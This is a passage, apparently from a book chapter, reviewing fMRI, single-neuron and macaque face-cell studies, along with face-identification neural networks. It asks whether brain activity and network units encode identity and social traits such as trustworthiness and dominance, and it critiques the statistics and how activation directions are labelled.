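In *FFA and OFA encode distinct types of face identity information*, Tsantani, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2021) compared many explanations of the same brain activity in three regions on the right side of the brain that respond strongly to faces: the fusiform face area (FFA), the occipital face area (OFA) and the posterior superior temporal sulcus. Thirty people watched silent videos of 12 celebrities. They pressed a button when they saw or heard a famous person who wasn't one of the 12, so they had no reason to prepare a trait judgement. On another day, the participants rated each celebrity for trustworthiness, dominance, attractiveness and how positive or negative the face seemed (valence).

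The researchers measured how well each region distinguished between every pair of celebrities, using different videos to calculate and test the distances. They compared these distances with 13 models of how the celebrities differ. Some models used ratings and others used image properties. One used OpenFace, a neural network trained to group photographs of the same person. The table gives the average correlations for some of the models, where "n.s." means not statistically significant.

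| Model of the differences | FFA | OFA |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements of visual similarity | 0.11 | 0.04 (n.s.) |
| All four trait ratings together | 0.10 | 0.08 (n.s.) |
| OpenFace | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Attractiveness | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Gender | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Valence | 0.06 | −0.02 (n.s.) |
| Dominance | 0.06 (n.s.) | 0.06 (n.s.) |
| Trustworthiness | 0.04 (n.s.) | 0.01 (n.s.) |
| Pixels of the face | 0.04 (n.s.) | 0.22 |

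No model was significantly related to the third region's activity.

The correlations are small partly because brain-imaging data are noisy, and even a perfect model couldn't predict the noise. Tsantani and colleagues estimated how well a model could do by comparing each person's brain distances with the average of everyone else's. For the FFA, this correlation was 0.14, and the combined trait model reached about three-quarters of that.

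The FFA therefore seems to carry information related to traits, but this doesn't show that it represents them. No model fitted the FFA significantly better than any other, even though the models included OpenFace and one that only recorded whether two people were the same gender. Neither trustworthiness nor dominance correlated significantly with the FFA on its own. That may be partly because participants disagreed about who looked trustworthy. Each participant's distances on this trait had an average correlation of only 0.24 with the other participants' distances, compared with 0.63 for attractiveness.

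The ratings may also reflect what participants knew about the celebrities as well as what they saw in their faces. The researchers defined dominance as "having power and influence over other people", and a participant didn't need to study Obama's face to know that he had both.

### A search for neurons at either end of a trait

*fMRI repetition suppression reveals no sensitivity to trait judgments from faces* (Butler, Ward and colleagues, 2018) used a different method, repetition suppression. Neurons often respond less when a feature is repeated. If a region has one group of neurons for extraverted-looking faces and another for introverted-looking ones, two extraverted-looking faces in a row should produce a weaker response than one of each.

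The researchers altered photographs of women to resemble the average face of the 15 women who scored highest, or the 15 who scored lowest, on a questionnaire. They did this for extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism and physical health. In the scanner, 28 people rated how well statements such as "Is the life of the party" fitted each face. The alterations clearly changed the ratings for every characteristic except agreeableness. The difference was largest for extraversion, at about two standard deviations.

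Yet Butler and colleagues found no repetition suppression in regions involved in perceiving faces or in thinking about other people's minds, nor in a wider search that included part of the right middle temporal gyrus. Each participant completed 136 trials in which the same end of the trait was repeated and 136 in which it changed, so the researchers were reasonably confident that they could have detected a moderate effect.

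This doesn't contradict Freeman's result, because the study didn't test trustworthiness or dominance, and agreeableness, the closest trait to trustworthiness, didn't affect the ratings. The method also measures a region's average response, whereas RSA compares patterns across its voxels. Butler and colleagues suggest that the same neurons may respond to both ends of a trait. A direction in activation space could work this way, with some neurons firing slightly more and others slightly less as a face looks more extraverted.

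### Recordings from single neurons

Cao, Todorov and colleagues (2022), in *Task Modulation of Single-Neuron Activity in the Human Amygdala and Hippocampus*, recorded single neurons in six patients undergoing epilepsy monitoring. They recorded from the amygdala, which is important for emotion, and the hippocampus, which is important for memory. The patients saw the 300 computer-generated faces that Oosterhof and Todorov had used, each for 1.5 seconds. They rated the faces from 1 to 4 for trustworthiness in one task and for dominance in another.

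The researchers analysed 290 neurons from the trustworthiness task and 340 from the dominance task, with 143 neurons counted in both. They compared the neural distances between faces with distances in a space of nine traits, based on other people's average ratings of the faces. When the patients judged trustworthiness, the correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.016 and statistically significant (p = 0.003). When they judged dominance, it was 0.007 and not significant (p = 0.06).

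These correlations are very small. Suppose we choose two pairs of faces at random and use the trait space to guess which pair produces the more different neural responses. With no correlation, we would be right 50 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.016, we would be right about 50.5 per cent of the time, and with 0.007, about 50.2 per cent.

Such a small correlation can be significant because 300 faces make 44,850 pairs. These pairs aren't independent, since each face belongs to 299 of them, so the researchers shuffled the faces 1,000 times and checked how often chance produced a correlation as large. The result is good evidence that the neurons' activity is related to the trait ratings. It doesn't show that the relationship is strong, that the brain uses it, or that traits are the best description of what the neurons respond to.

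The small correlation also doesn't show that the brain represents traits weakly. A neuron's firing over a second and a half is a noisy measure, and the electrodes reached a tiny fraction of the neurons in each region. If repeated measurements of the neural distances had a correlation of only 0.01 with each other, even a perfect model could achieve a correlation of only about 0.1, and 0.016 would be about a sixth of that. We would need an estimate like Tsantani and colleagues' to tell whether the signal is weak or is strong but poorly measured.

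The results for single neurons are just as weak. In the trustworthiness task, the correlation between a neuron's firing and the trustworthiness ratings averaged 0.0076, with a standard deviation of 0.066 across neurons. With 300 faces, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.058, so most of the variation between neurons could be noise.

The choice of traits may also have affected the comparison. Besides trustworthiness and dominance, the nine traits included how mean, frightening, threatening and likable a face looked. These mostly concern whether a face makes a good or bad impression, so neurons that tracked only this impression could match the nine-trait space. This might also help explain why the match was better when the patients were judging trustworthiness.

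The same group has found links between traits and neurons using photographs of real people. *Distinct neurocognitive bases for social trait judgments of faces* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2022) used 500 photographs of 50 celebrities. In one comparison, the neural responses matched ratings of trustworthiness and warmth less well when the raters were autistic. However, the researchers averaged the responses across neurons before comparing celebrities. This keeps only the direction in activation space that gives every neuron the same weight, so the comparison provides little evidence about any other direction.

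### How the question changes the response

Cao and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the task affects how neurons respond to the same faces. On average, neurons fired very slightly more for trustworthy-looking faces when patients judged trustworthiness (mean correlation 0.0076) and very slightly less when they judged dominance (−0.0075). This difference was significant, but the corresponding difference for dominance ratings was not quite significant.

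Among the 143 neurons recorded in both tasks, a neuron's correlation with trustworthiness in one task was almost unrelated to its correlation in the other. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.013. If we treat each set as the weights of a trustworthiness direction, the two directions would be almost at right angles, so a direction fitted while patients judged trustworthiness would be almost useless while they judged dominance.

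This could mean that the brain uses a different code for each task, or that the neurons' correlations are mostly noise. Cao and colleagues checked the results for consistency within each task. For the neurons they classed as encoding a trait, correlations from one set of trials predicted those from another well, at 0.76 for trustworthiness and 0.78 for dominance. But if they chose those neurons because their correlations were significant across all the trials, even neurons unrelated to the trait would give a figure of about 0.7.

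*A Flexible Neural Representation of Faces in the Human Brain* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2020), an earlier fMRI study by the same group, also found that brain responses to faces depend on the task. The researchers analysed data from 25 people who judged the same 300 faces. When they judged trustworthiness, activity in several face regions varied with how trustworthy the faces looked, and the right amygdala responded more to untrustworthy-looking faces. When they judged dominance, much of this relationship disappeared. In the right OFA, for example, it was no longer significant.

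However, the method exaggerates this difference. The researchers selected voxels whose activity tracked a trait while people judged that trait, then examined the same voxels during the other task. Some voxels will have passed the first test by chance, and these would look weaker in any second test. The single-neuron comparison avoids this problem because it included all the neurons.

The fMRI study also found parts of the right OFA and FFA that responded more to trustworthy- and untrustworthy-looking faces than to faces in between. A direction labelled "trustworthiness" describes this response badly because it puts the two kinds of face at opposite ends. The response might instead reflect how unusual a face is, which in Valentine's model is its distance from the average face.

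If activity tracks trustworthiness only when people are asked about it, the activity may represent their answer. In the single-neuron study, some neurons tracked the patients' answers. Cao and colleagues excluded them and still found a similar pattern, but neurons that tracked the answers more weakly would have remained, and they could matter because the overall effect is so small. The task might also affect how much attention people pay to features relevant to the question. Patients looked at the eyes and mouth about as much in one task as in the other, so a difference in where they looked probably doesn't explain the result.

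### Neurons that respond to a region of face space

Cao and colleagues also tested whether the neurons responded to facial features rather than traits. They described each face with 50 measures of shape and 50 of skin texture. Distances based on these features didn't match the neural distances, and neither did distances from a face-recognition network. The match with the trait space in the trustworthiness task remained significant after they controlled for the features. But this is another control for overall similarity, so it would miss neurons that responded to only a few features.

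The researchers then looked for neurons whose firing rose steadily along some direction in the feature space. They found 18 of 290 in the trustworthiness task and 19 of 340 in the dominance task, slightly more than the 5 per cent expected by chance. This seems to be only weak evidence against the idea that the neurons represent features, because the test was demanding. It had to estimate 100 weights from 210 faces and then predict each neuron's response to the other 90. In Oosterhof and Todorov's model, trustworthiness is itself a direction in a similar feature space, so a neuron that tracked it steadily should also follow a direction in the features. Since the test could miss such a neuron, its results can't show that the neurons respond to traits instead of features.

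Some neurons did respond to features in another way, by firing more for faces in one part of the feature space. Such a neuron might respond to faces that are fairly round and fairly dark-skinned, but not to faces that are rounder or darker. In the simplest version of the space, with one dimension for shape and one for skin colour, 8 per cent of neurons did this in the trustworthiness task and 10 per cent in the dominance task, which wasn't a significant difference. Cao and colleagues caution that they used an easier test for these neurons, without checking its predictions on new faces, so we can't compare the two kinds of coding directly.

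More recent work applies this idea to identity. Neuroscientists have traditionally thought that neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus respond to a particular person regardless of how that person looks. In *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask how the brain gets from visual features to such a representation. *A human single-neuron dataset for face perception* describes the group's proposal that some neurons respond to people who look alike, and that a code for individual people could develop from this.

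Neurons that each respond to one region of face space can still produce a trait direction in activation space. Suppose one neuron responds to faces that look untrustworthy, another to faces in the middle and a third to faces that look trustworthy. None of them tracks trustworthiness steadily across the whole range, but the third neuron's activity minus the first's rises from untrustworthy-looking faces through the middle to trustworthy-looking ones. The direction (−1, 0, 1) therefore carries information about how trustworthy a face looks, but the brain uses it only if later neurons combine the activity in roughly this way.

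The evidence linking particular facial features to traits is mixed. *Encoding of facial features by single neurons in the human amygdala* reports that neurons responding differently when people look at the eyes or the mouth also correlate with perceived traits. In the 2022 recordings, however, the overlap between such neurons and those that tracked traits was no greater than expected by chance.

### Whose impression does the activity follow?

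None of these studies changed brain activity to see whether people's judgements would change. Cao and colleagues cite research on people with brain damage as evidence that the amygdala is important for judging trustworthiness. But damage to the amygdala disrupts everything it does, so this research can't show whether a particular direction in its activity is responsible for those judgements.

Differences between people could help separate the explanations. Activity that represents a person's own impression should follow that person's ratings when they differ from everyone else's. Tsantani and colleagues found that correlations with the rating models were generally lower with each participant's own ratings than with the group's average. Cao and colleagues chose average ratings because earlier research had found that these predict brain responses better. These findings might suggest that the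 activity follows features that affect most people's impressions.

But averages are also less noisy. Suppose you rate a set of faces once, and your ratings correlate at 0.6 with your lasting impressions of those faces, because you sometimes press the wrong button or change your mind. If other people largely agree with you, their average ratings might correlate at 0.7 with your lasting impressions. The average would then predict your brain activity better than your own ratings would, even if the activity represented only your own impressions.

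To test this, researchers could ask each person to rate the same faces many times, then look at the faces on which that person consistently disagrees with others. Suppose most people think Ben looks untrustworthy, but you always rate him as trustworthy. If your brain responds to Ben as it does to other faces you find trustworthy, its activity follows your impression. If it responds as it does to faces most people distrust, it probably follows features that influence their judgment but not yours. The researchers could record this activity while you judge something unrelated, such as Ben's age, so that it wouldn't simply reflect the answer you were about to give.

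## Directions encoded by face cells in macaques

Neuroscientists know much more about individual face cells in macaques than in people. These neurons respond far more strongly to faces than to other things. A macaque's face patches contain many of them, and researchers can locate the patches with a brain scanner before inserting electrodes. In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Chang and Tsao (2017) found that a face cell's firing rate depends on where a face lies along a single direction in a space of faces.

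The directions in the human recordings combine the activity of many cells, but a face cell's preferred axis is a direction in a feature space, whose coordinates describe the face in the picture. Oosterhof and Todorov's trustworthiness direction also lies in a feature space, so a cell's preferred axis could in principle be a trait direction.

### The rule for a single cell

Chang and Tsao started with 200 photographs of people facing the camera. They marked 58 landmarks on each photograph, whose positions describe the shape of the face. They then warped every photograph to move its landmarks to the average positions, so that the remaining differences were in appearance, such as how dark the eyes and hair were. Separate principal components analyses of shape and appearance gave 25 dimensions each. Each face can therefore be described by 50 numbers, which are all zero for the average face.

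The researchers generated 2,000 new faces from this space and showed them to two macaques for 150 milliseconds at a time. They recorded 205 cells, about half in the middle face patches (ML and MF) and half in AM, a patch further forward that seems to be the final stage of face processing in this part of the brain. To a good approximation, a cell's response r to a face follows the rule

r = c·f + c₀.

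Here f is the list of the face's features, c is the list of the cell's weights, and c₀ is the cell's response to the average face. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the products. The weights c are the cell's preferred axis.

Suppose there are only three features, and a cell has c = (2, 1, 0) and c₀ = 10 spikes per second. A face at (1, 0, 5) produces a response of 2 + 0 + 0 + 10 = 12. A face at (0, 2, −3) produces 0 + 2 + 0 + 10, which is also 12. The faces differ by (1, −2, 8), which is at right angles to c, and any such difference leaves this cell's response unchanged. The third feature never affects the response, and a rise of 1 in the first feature cancels a fall of 2 in the second. A face at (2, 1, 0) produces a response of 15.

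The real cells' responses rose steadily from one end of the preferred axis to the other. On average, a cell's response varied significantly with about six of the 50 features. Responses depended mostly on shape in the middle patches and mostly on appearance in AM. In Shea's terms, a cell's firing rates could form an organised family, but only if later neurons rely on the relation between firing rate and position on the axis.

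### Faces that one cell can't tell apart

In a 50-dimensional space, 49 dimensions are at right angles to a cell's axis. These are its null directions, and if the rule is correct, moving a face along any of them should not change the cell's response. Some cells in AM respond to only a few people, whichever way those people are facing, and researchers had thought that such a cell might detect a particular person. If so, its response should instead fall as a face moves away from that person's face in any direction, including the null ones.

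Chang and Tsao found that responses barely changed along the null directions, even in cells that responded to very few faces. To test this directly, they worked out a cell's preferred axis while still recording from it, then generated 144 faces that varied along that axis and along a null direction. In 22 cells tested this way, responses varied only 8.5 per cent as much along null directions as along the preferred axis. Faces that look very different to us could produce nearly the same response, which may explain why some cells respond to a handful of people who don't look alike.

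The rule also predicted responses to new faces, explaining 57 per cent of the variance in them. A model in which each cell's response depends on how close a face is to one stored face explained 42 per cent. Because the recordings are noisy, even a perfect model could have explained only about 71 per cent.

However, the null directions are null only within this space, which Chang and Tsao built from neutral human faces. They expect that expressions or monkey faces would add more axes. A cell that responds equally to two neutral faces might respond differently if one of them smiled.

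### What 205 cells can tell an observer

The first cell responds equally to (1, 0, 5) and (0, 2, −3), but we can distinguish these faces by adding a second cell with weights of (0, 1, 0). If we subtract the second cell's response from the first's, leaving out their baseline rates, we get twice the value of the first feature, which is 2 for the first face and 0 for the second. With enough cells whose axes differ, we can work out every feature.

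Chang and Tsao did this with the real recordings. They fitted a linear decoder to the responses to 1,999 faces, used it to estimate the 50 features of the remaining face from the cells' activity, and turned the estimates into a picture. The pictures strongly resembled the faces the monkeys had seen. Using the estimates, the researchers picked the right face out of 40 about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent by chance.

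An advantage of this code, according to Chang and Tsao, is that other brain areas could use the same cells for many purposes, such as recognising a person, telling men from women or noticing that a friend looks different today. But this flexibility also means that if we can recover all 50 features, we can recover any weighted sum of them. That includes any trait that varies roughly in a straight line through the space, as trustworthiness does in Oosterhof and Todorov's computer model. Decoding such a trait would therefore tell us almost nothing new about these cells. We would need to know which weighted sums later neurons compute, and these recordings don't show that.

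Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary on the paper, reject the claim that it cracked the code for recognising individual faces. They note that researchers had long known that face cells respond differently to different faces, and had already proposed that many cells together identify a person. They call the rival idea, that a single cell fires for a single face, a straw man. They seem right that the general idea wasn't new, but the earlier proposals didn't predict which very different faces would produce the same response in a given cell.

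### The researchers' axes and the cells' axes

As in the other face spaces, we could rotate the axes and the cell's weights together without changing the rule's predictions. We therefore can't conclude from the data that any of the researchers' 50 axes has a special role in the brain.

Chang and Tsao argue that their axes were "not arbitrary but meaningful" because every point in the space is a realistic face. They also tried 50 components calculated from the pictures' pixels without first aligning the landmarks, and these explained only about 30 per cent of the variance in the cells' responses. This is good evidence that the responses are simpler to describe in terms of shape and appearance than in terms of pixels, but it doesn't support the choice of these particular axes within the space.

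Even a picture of what a cell responds to depends partly on how researchers choose to scale the features. Suppose we measure the second feature in units half as large, so that its values double. The example cell's weights become (2, 0.5, 0), and its predicted responses don't change. On the original scale, a step along the cell's axis changed the second feature by half as much as the first. On the new scale, a step changes the second feature by a quarter as much as the first, or an eighth in the original units. If we generated a row of faces along the axis, we would get different faces on the two scales and might name the cell differently. The sets of faces that produce equal responses would be the same on both scales, so they are a safer description of the cell than the row of faces.

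Most of the axes have no everyday name. The first shape dimension changes the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes at once, and a typical cell combines several such dimensions. The Simons Foundation's *Face Recognition Relies on Surprisingly Simple Code* (2017) gives the distance between the eyes as an example of what the cells encode, which makes the axes sound easier to name than they are.

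Some of this awkwardness could come from the coordinates. Suppose a cell responds only to the distance between the eyes, and the researchers' dimensions are "eyes further apart and mouth wider" and "eyes further apart and mouth narrower". The cell will seem to respond to a mixture of the two dimensions, although its response has a simple description. In *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, researchers swapped the eyes, mouths, heads and bodies of macaques in realistic pictures. They found that cells in AM and a nearby patch responded mainly to local features, and hardly at all to particular combinations of them. This is compatible with the rule, because a weighted sum also has no special response to a combination. But it suggests that "eyes" or "mouth" might describe many cells better than a direction through 50 whole-face dimensions does.

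The broader labels "shape" and "appearance" are imprecise too. *Information-theoretical analysis of the neural code for decoupled face representation* explains that the appearance dimensions also carry information about the face's shape in depth, because of how the face reflects light. Blauch and Behrmann (2019) question whether the brain lines up each face with a flat template before analysing its appearance, as the researchers' method did. They think a study of how people perceive faces in three dimensions gives reason to doubt it. The model can predict a cell's firing even if the brain doesn't take this step.

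### Single cells and single network units

Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, looked for axes that do have names. They reused recordings of 159 cells in AM, made while two macaques looked at 2,100 photographs of faces, and compared the cells with the units of a β-VAE. This network learns to reproduce a picture after reducing it to the values of a few units, much as Cottrell's face network did. During training, a penalty with weight β encourages these units to vary independently of one another. The researchers gave the network no labels for age, gender or hair.

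To find out what a unit encoded, they changed its value, kept the others fixed and looked at the resulting pictures. Some units changed the hairstyle, others changed the apparent age or the shape of the face, and one added or removed a smile.

The researchers then predicted each cell's firing from all the units together and checked whether one unit received most of the weight. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 would mean that the cell mostly matches the first unit, while three equal weights would mean that it matches a mixture. The researchers call this measure alignment. The β-VAE's alignment score was about as high as that of random groups of real cells compared with the full set, and higher than that of every rival model, including the shape and appearance dimensions. Across 400 versions of the network, those that separated the factors better also tended to match the cells better, with a correlation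 of 0.96.

The most important comparison used artificial cells, each a random mixture of the real ones. The β-VAE matched these much less well than the real cells. Most methods of comparing a network with a brain, including RSA, can't provide this kind of evidence. Chang and Tsao had shown that cells have preferred axes but left open whether those axes are special. Higgins and colleagues' result suggests they are, since a network that separates independent factors finds similar axes.

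The match between units and cells was far from complete. A high alignment score means that one unit contributes most of the prediction of a cell's activity, but the prediction can still be weak. For only about 10 per cent of the cells, a single β-VAE unit explained more than half as much variance as all 50 dimensions of the best shape and appearance model. The whole β-VAE also explained less of the cells' activity than that model did, and the researchers say that its few dimensions aren't enough to describe faces fully. Still, when they chose the single best cell for each unit, 12 cells were enough to reconstruct recognisable versions of faces new to the network, while the two closest alternative networks needed 27 and 30.

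The evidence for the units' names is weaker than the evidence that the units match cells. The researchers asked 300 people to label each of 11 units from 17 options, including "none of the above". On average, 32.1 per cent chose the most popular label, compared with 11.8 per cent expected by chance. So for a typical unit, about two-thirds of people chose something other than the researchers' name for it. The share choosing the most popular label ranged from 10.9 per cent for the least clear unit to 70.5 per cent for the clearest. One cell matched the unit named "gender", but "jaw" or "eyebrows" might describe that unit equally well.

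The units also depend on the photographs used to train the network. The network learned from mirror images of the pictures the monkeys saw, and when the researchers used a more suitable collection of faces, it learned at least twice as many separate dimensions. If most of the older people in a collection had short hair, a network would be less likely to learn separate units for age and hair length. Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*, applied a similar network to human brain scans and found that people could interpret most of its dimensions, which included lighting, head rotation and hairstyle. But scans can't show whether single human neurons match single units.

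### Familiar faces have a different axis

All these studies assume that a cell has one preferred axis. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (She, Benna and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a cell keeps the same axis for familiar faces. The team recorded from AM and two other face patches, one in the perirhinal cortex, which is important for visual memory, and one at the front tip of the temporal lobe. The monkeys saw 1,000 unfamiliar monkey faces mixed with 36 familiar ones. Some of the familiar faces belonged to monkeys they knew, and they had seen the rest in pictures and videos every day for at least a month.

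Thirty-six faces give only a rough estimate of a cell's axis, so the researchers needed a baseline. They estimated the axis from 36 of the unfamiliar faces and measured its similarity to the axis from the other 964. They then did the same with the 36 familiar faces. At first, the familiar axes were just as similar to the axes from the 964 unfamiliar faces. In AM, they began to diverge from those axes about 105 milliseconds after a face appeared. The same happened somewhat later in the perirhinal patch, but the effect was much weaker at the tip of the temporal lobe.

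Familiarity changed the order of a cell's responses to different faces, so it didn't simply weaken them all. Halving responses of 15, 12 and 10, for example, gives 7.5, 6 and 5, which leaves the faces in the same order. In the recordings, the familiar faces that produced the strongest responses often lay in the middle of the cell's ramp. Low-contrast faces, which should simply weaken the response, didn't change the axis. The difference between familiar and unfamiliar faces also remained when the researchers compared 30 of each with closely matched features.

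Because of this change, a decoder fitted to unfamiliar faces recovered the features of familiar faces early in the response but did so poorly later. A direction in activation space fitted to unfamiliar faces and labeled "face width" would therefore have given inaccurate widths for the faces of the monkeys' companions late in the response.

She and colleagues also showed that a label for familiarity can easily be wrong. In one experiment, about two-thirds of the faces were familiar, and the cells responded less to those on average. In the experiment with 1,000 unfamiliar faces, the cells responded more to the familiar ones, even when the researchers compared the same pictures. Someone who saw only the first experiment could have labeled a low average firing rate as a sign of familiarity, when it seems to depend on how often familiar faces appear. In AM, the researchers could also decode familiarity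 after only 95 milliseconds from a different signal, a pattern in which some cells fired more and others less. The direction they used was at right angles to the directions for facial features.

### A code that changes after a tenth of a second

In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) found an even larger change, and it didn't require familiar faces. Neuroscientists disagreed about whether face cells have a special code for faces or use the same code for faces and other objects. If the code is the same, a cell should have the same preferred axis for both. To compare the axes, the researchers represented faces and objects in the same space, with 60 dimensions calculated from AlexNet, a network trained to recognise objects. They recorded from ML and AM in three macaques while showing them 1,525 photographs of human faces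 and 1,392 pictures of objects.

In responses averaged from 50 to 220 milliseconds, the two axes seemed unrelated. The cells' object axes mostly pointed towards the part of the space that contains faces, so the cells fired more for objects that were closer to faces in the network's space. But their face axes pointed in many directions. The correlation between the cells' weights on the first dimension for faces and for objects was only 0.16.

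The researchers then calculated the axes separately for each 20-millisecond window and found that the face axis changed over time, which the average had hidden. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds, a cell's face axis was similar to its object axis. At about 100 milliseconds, the face axis turned away from the object axis, which did not change. In the first two dimensions of the space, the face axis clearly reversed direction in 62 per cent of the ML cells they analysed and 57 per cent of those in AM. The cells changed together, in less than 20 milliseconds.

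Suppose the example cell has c = (2, 1, 0) before the switch and c = (−2, 0, 3) after it. Increasing the first feature by 1 raises the cell's firing by 2 before the switch and lowers it by 2 afterward. The faces at (1, 0, 5) and (0, 2, −3), which produced identical responses before the switch, now produce responses 13 above the baseline and 9 below it. Averaging the two periods equally gives an axis of (0, 0.5, 1.5). From this axis, we would conclude that the first feature has no effect on the cell, although it has a strong effect in both periods. Chang and Tsao measured responses from 50 to 300 milliseconds after a face appeared, so their axes may combine an earlier code with a later one.

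Shi and colleagues tested several more mundane explanations. Artificial units designed to have a single axis did not show the effect. Strong firing alone didn't explain the switch either, since pictures of animal bodies without faces produced stronger responses than some faces did but didn't cause a switch. Some degraded pictures of faces caused a switch despite producing weak responses. The results were similar when the researchers used a different network to describe the faces.

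They think the early code helps to detect faces and the later one helps to tell them apart. Once a picture clearly shows a face, registering how face-like it is becomes less useful. After the switch, cells began to respond to new features that differ between people. One cell's new direction ran from faces with close-set eyes, a sharp chin, a masculine look and light skin to faces with wide-set eyes, a round chin, a feminine look and dark skin, so it could be named after any of these four features.

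Decoding supports this account. The later activity gave better reconstructions of individual faces than the early activity when many cells were used, but worse ones when only a few were. A decoder fitted to one period failed completely to reconstruct faces from the other. In addition to reversals, the cells gained and lost other features, and activity varied along more dimensions than before. If every cell's axis had only reversed, the distances between faces would have stayed the same, and a decoder fitted to the early activity would have produced something like an antiface from the later activity.

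### Can a label include the time and the stimulus?

A fixed label for one of these cells, or for a direction in their combined activity, is correct only if the same change in firing always stands for the same change in the face. For most of the cells, it doesn't. If "masculine" fits a cell's preferred axis at 80 milliseconds, "feminine" may fit it better at 130. Pohl and colleagues describe this as a lack of invariance to time. The other 38 per cent of cells in ML didn't clearly reverse in the first two dimensions, but a fixed label could still be wrong for them, because their preferred axes could change direction in the other 58.

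We could use more specific labels instead, such as "more like a face" for a cell's firing in the first 100 milliseconds, whatever the picture shows, and a particular mixture of facial features after that if the picture shows a face. Some evidence supports such labels. The later face axis was stable once it had formed, with similar weights at 120–140 and 160–180 milliseconds, and the axes predicted responses to pictures that the researchers hadn't used to fit them. The early label also applies to most of the cells, since their object axes point in roughly the same direction.

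We could keep any label by adding conditions whenever it fails. After She and colleagues' results, we would need one label for familiar faces and another for unfamiliar ones, and further experiments might require more. Such a list could describe every recording perfectly without helping us predict what the cells will do next. We should therefore add only conditions that make a difference in the brain.

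The switch seems to meet this requirement. Shi and colleagues devised a score for single pictures that measures how much the cells' ranking by activity changes between an early and a late period. The score showed a clear switch for human and monkey faces, a variable one for dogs' faces and a weaker one for objects in which people see faces. The cells' activity therefore shows whether a picture has triggered the face code, so we don't need to decide beforehand what counts as a face.

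Later neurons would also have to respond differently to the same firing before and after the switch. They have no direct signal of how long ago a picture appeared, but the population's activity becomes sparser after the switch, with fewer cells doing most of the firing, and this could affect how later neurons respond. For familiar faces, the early familiarity signal could have a similar effect. Alternatively, some later neurons might receive mainly the early activity and others mainly the late activity. Nobody has yet shown that any of this happens. Shi and colleagues measured how well a decoder could tell faces apart, while the monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a spot. They cite an experiment in which electrical stimulation of the face patches distorted how faces looked but not other objects, so the patches do affect perception. But stimulation excites many cells with different axes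 at once, so it can't show that the brain uses a particular direction, or uses it only at a particular time.

The more specific labels make it easier to say what would count as an error. If the early activity means "this is a face", it is wrong when a power socket with two holes and a slot produces it. If the socket then triggers the switch, the cells begin to encode the features of a face that isn't there. We couldn't distinguish these two mistakes using a label that didn't specify the time of the activity. But an experimenter might be able to prevent the second mistake by correcting the first during the first 100 milliseconds.

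## Trait information in networks trained to recognise faces

Recordings from macaques can't show which combinations of face cells downstream neurons respond to. An artificial face-recognition network is easier to study because researchers can record all its units, change any of them and know exactly what task it was trained on. Researchers can also predict how warm or trustworthy a face looks from the activity of networks trained only to tell people apart.

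### Learning to tell people apart

Parde, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Social Trait Information in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Trained for Face Identification*, used a network trained on 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people. Its last layer had one unit for each person. For each photograph, the training program compared the network's output with the correct identity and adjusted the connections so that the correct person's unit would respond more strongly next time. The last layer can only identify people from the training set, so researchers use the 512-unit layer before it. Two photographs of the same person should produce similar patterns there, even if that person was not in the training set. Researchers usually measure this similarity by the cosine between the patterns.

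Other networks learn distances directly. With a triplet loss, the program takes a photograph, another of the same person and one of somebody else. The penalty is

max(0, d(same) − d(different) + m),

where d is the distance from the first photograph's pattern and m is a margin that the researchers choose. If the same person is 0.5 away, the other person is 0.6 away and the margin is 0.2, the penalty is 0.1, and the program adjusts the network to reduce it. If the other person is 0.9 away, the penalty is zero and nothing changes.

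Both methods base their penalties only on who is in each photograph, so they use no information about character and don't reward the network for matching people's opinions of a face. The network may still learn features that influence those opinions.

### Predicting impressions from an identity network

Parde's team asked 83 people, mostly students, to judge 280 photographs of 192 white people with neutral expressions. Each participant saw 70 photographs and rated whether each of 18 traits applied to the face perfectly, somewhat or not at all. The traits came from or were related to the Big Five, a standard model of personality. The researchers merged traits that people used almost interchangeably, so "warm", "sympathetic", "softhearted", "trusting", "helpful" and "reliable" became one trait. This left 11 traits, and neither trustworthiness nor dominance was among them. The first two principal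 components of the ratings still resembled the familiar ones, and the researchers interpreted them as approachability and dominance.

Given one pair of photographs of the same person and one pair of different people, the network would score the matching pair as more similar 99.5 per cent of the time. The researchers then fitted a linear regression to predict the 11 ratings from the 512 units. They tested it on each photograph after fitting it without any photographs of that person. The cosine between the predicted and actual ratings averaged 0.353, compared with 0.078 when they shuffled the ratings.

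They could also predict each trait separately better than chance. *Social Networks* (2020), a poster by the same team, gives the share of variance explained, which ranged from 0.11 for the worst-predicted trait to 0.39 for "impulsive".

The cosine rose to 0.533 when the researchers deleted the 27.5 per cent of units that contributed least to the regression. This figure is probably too high, because they used the same measure of accuracy to choose how many units to delete and compared the result with the original shuffled baseline. The rise does suggest that many units were adding noise, which isn't surprising with 512 units and only 280 photographs.

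Another of their results helps explain why an identity network would retain this information. Ratings of two photographs of the same person correlated at 0.56, compared with 0.13 for photographs of different people. Part of an impression is therefore consistent across photographs of a person, and an identity network relies on features that are consistent in this way.

But identity training may not be necessary for a network to carry trait information. Parde and colleagues cite a 2017 study, co-authored by Cottrell, that predicted trait ratings from several networks. A network trained to recognise objects predicted the ratings better than one trained to identify faces. The study didn't control for facial expression or lighting, so differences in these may have helped the object network.

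### Three sets of features and five sets of faces

Keles, Lin and Adolphs (2021), in *A Cautionary Note on Predicting Social Judgments from Faces*, compared the two kinds of network more carefully. They fitted their models to 183 portraits of white people with neutral expressions, using average ratings on 14 attributes, including trustworthy, dominant, feminine and happy. They did this with three sets of features:

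- 128 units from a network that had learned to identify 7,485 people from about three million photographs
- 26 principal components from a network that had learned to recognise objects
- 30 measurements of the face, such as nose width, chin length and the brightness of the skin

They tested the predictions on five sets of face images and ratings from other researchers' studies. Three sets were studio portraits, one was 504 photographs from Facebook, and one was Oosterhof and Todorov's 300 computer-generated faces.

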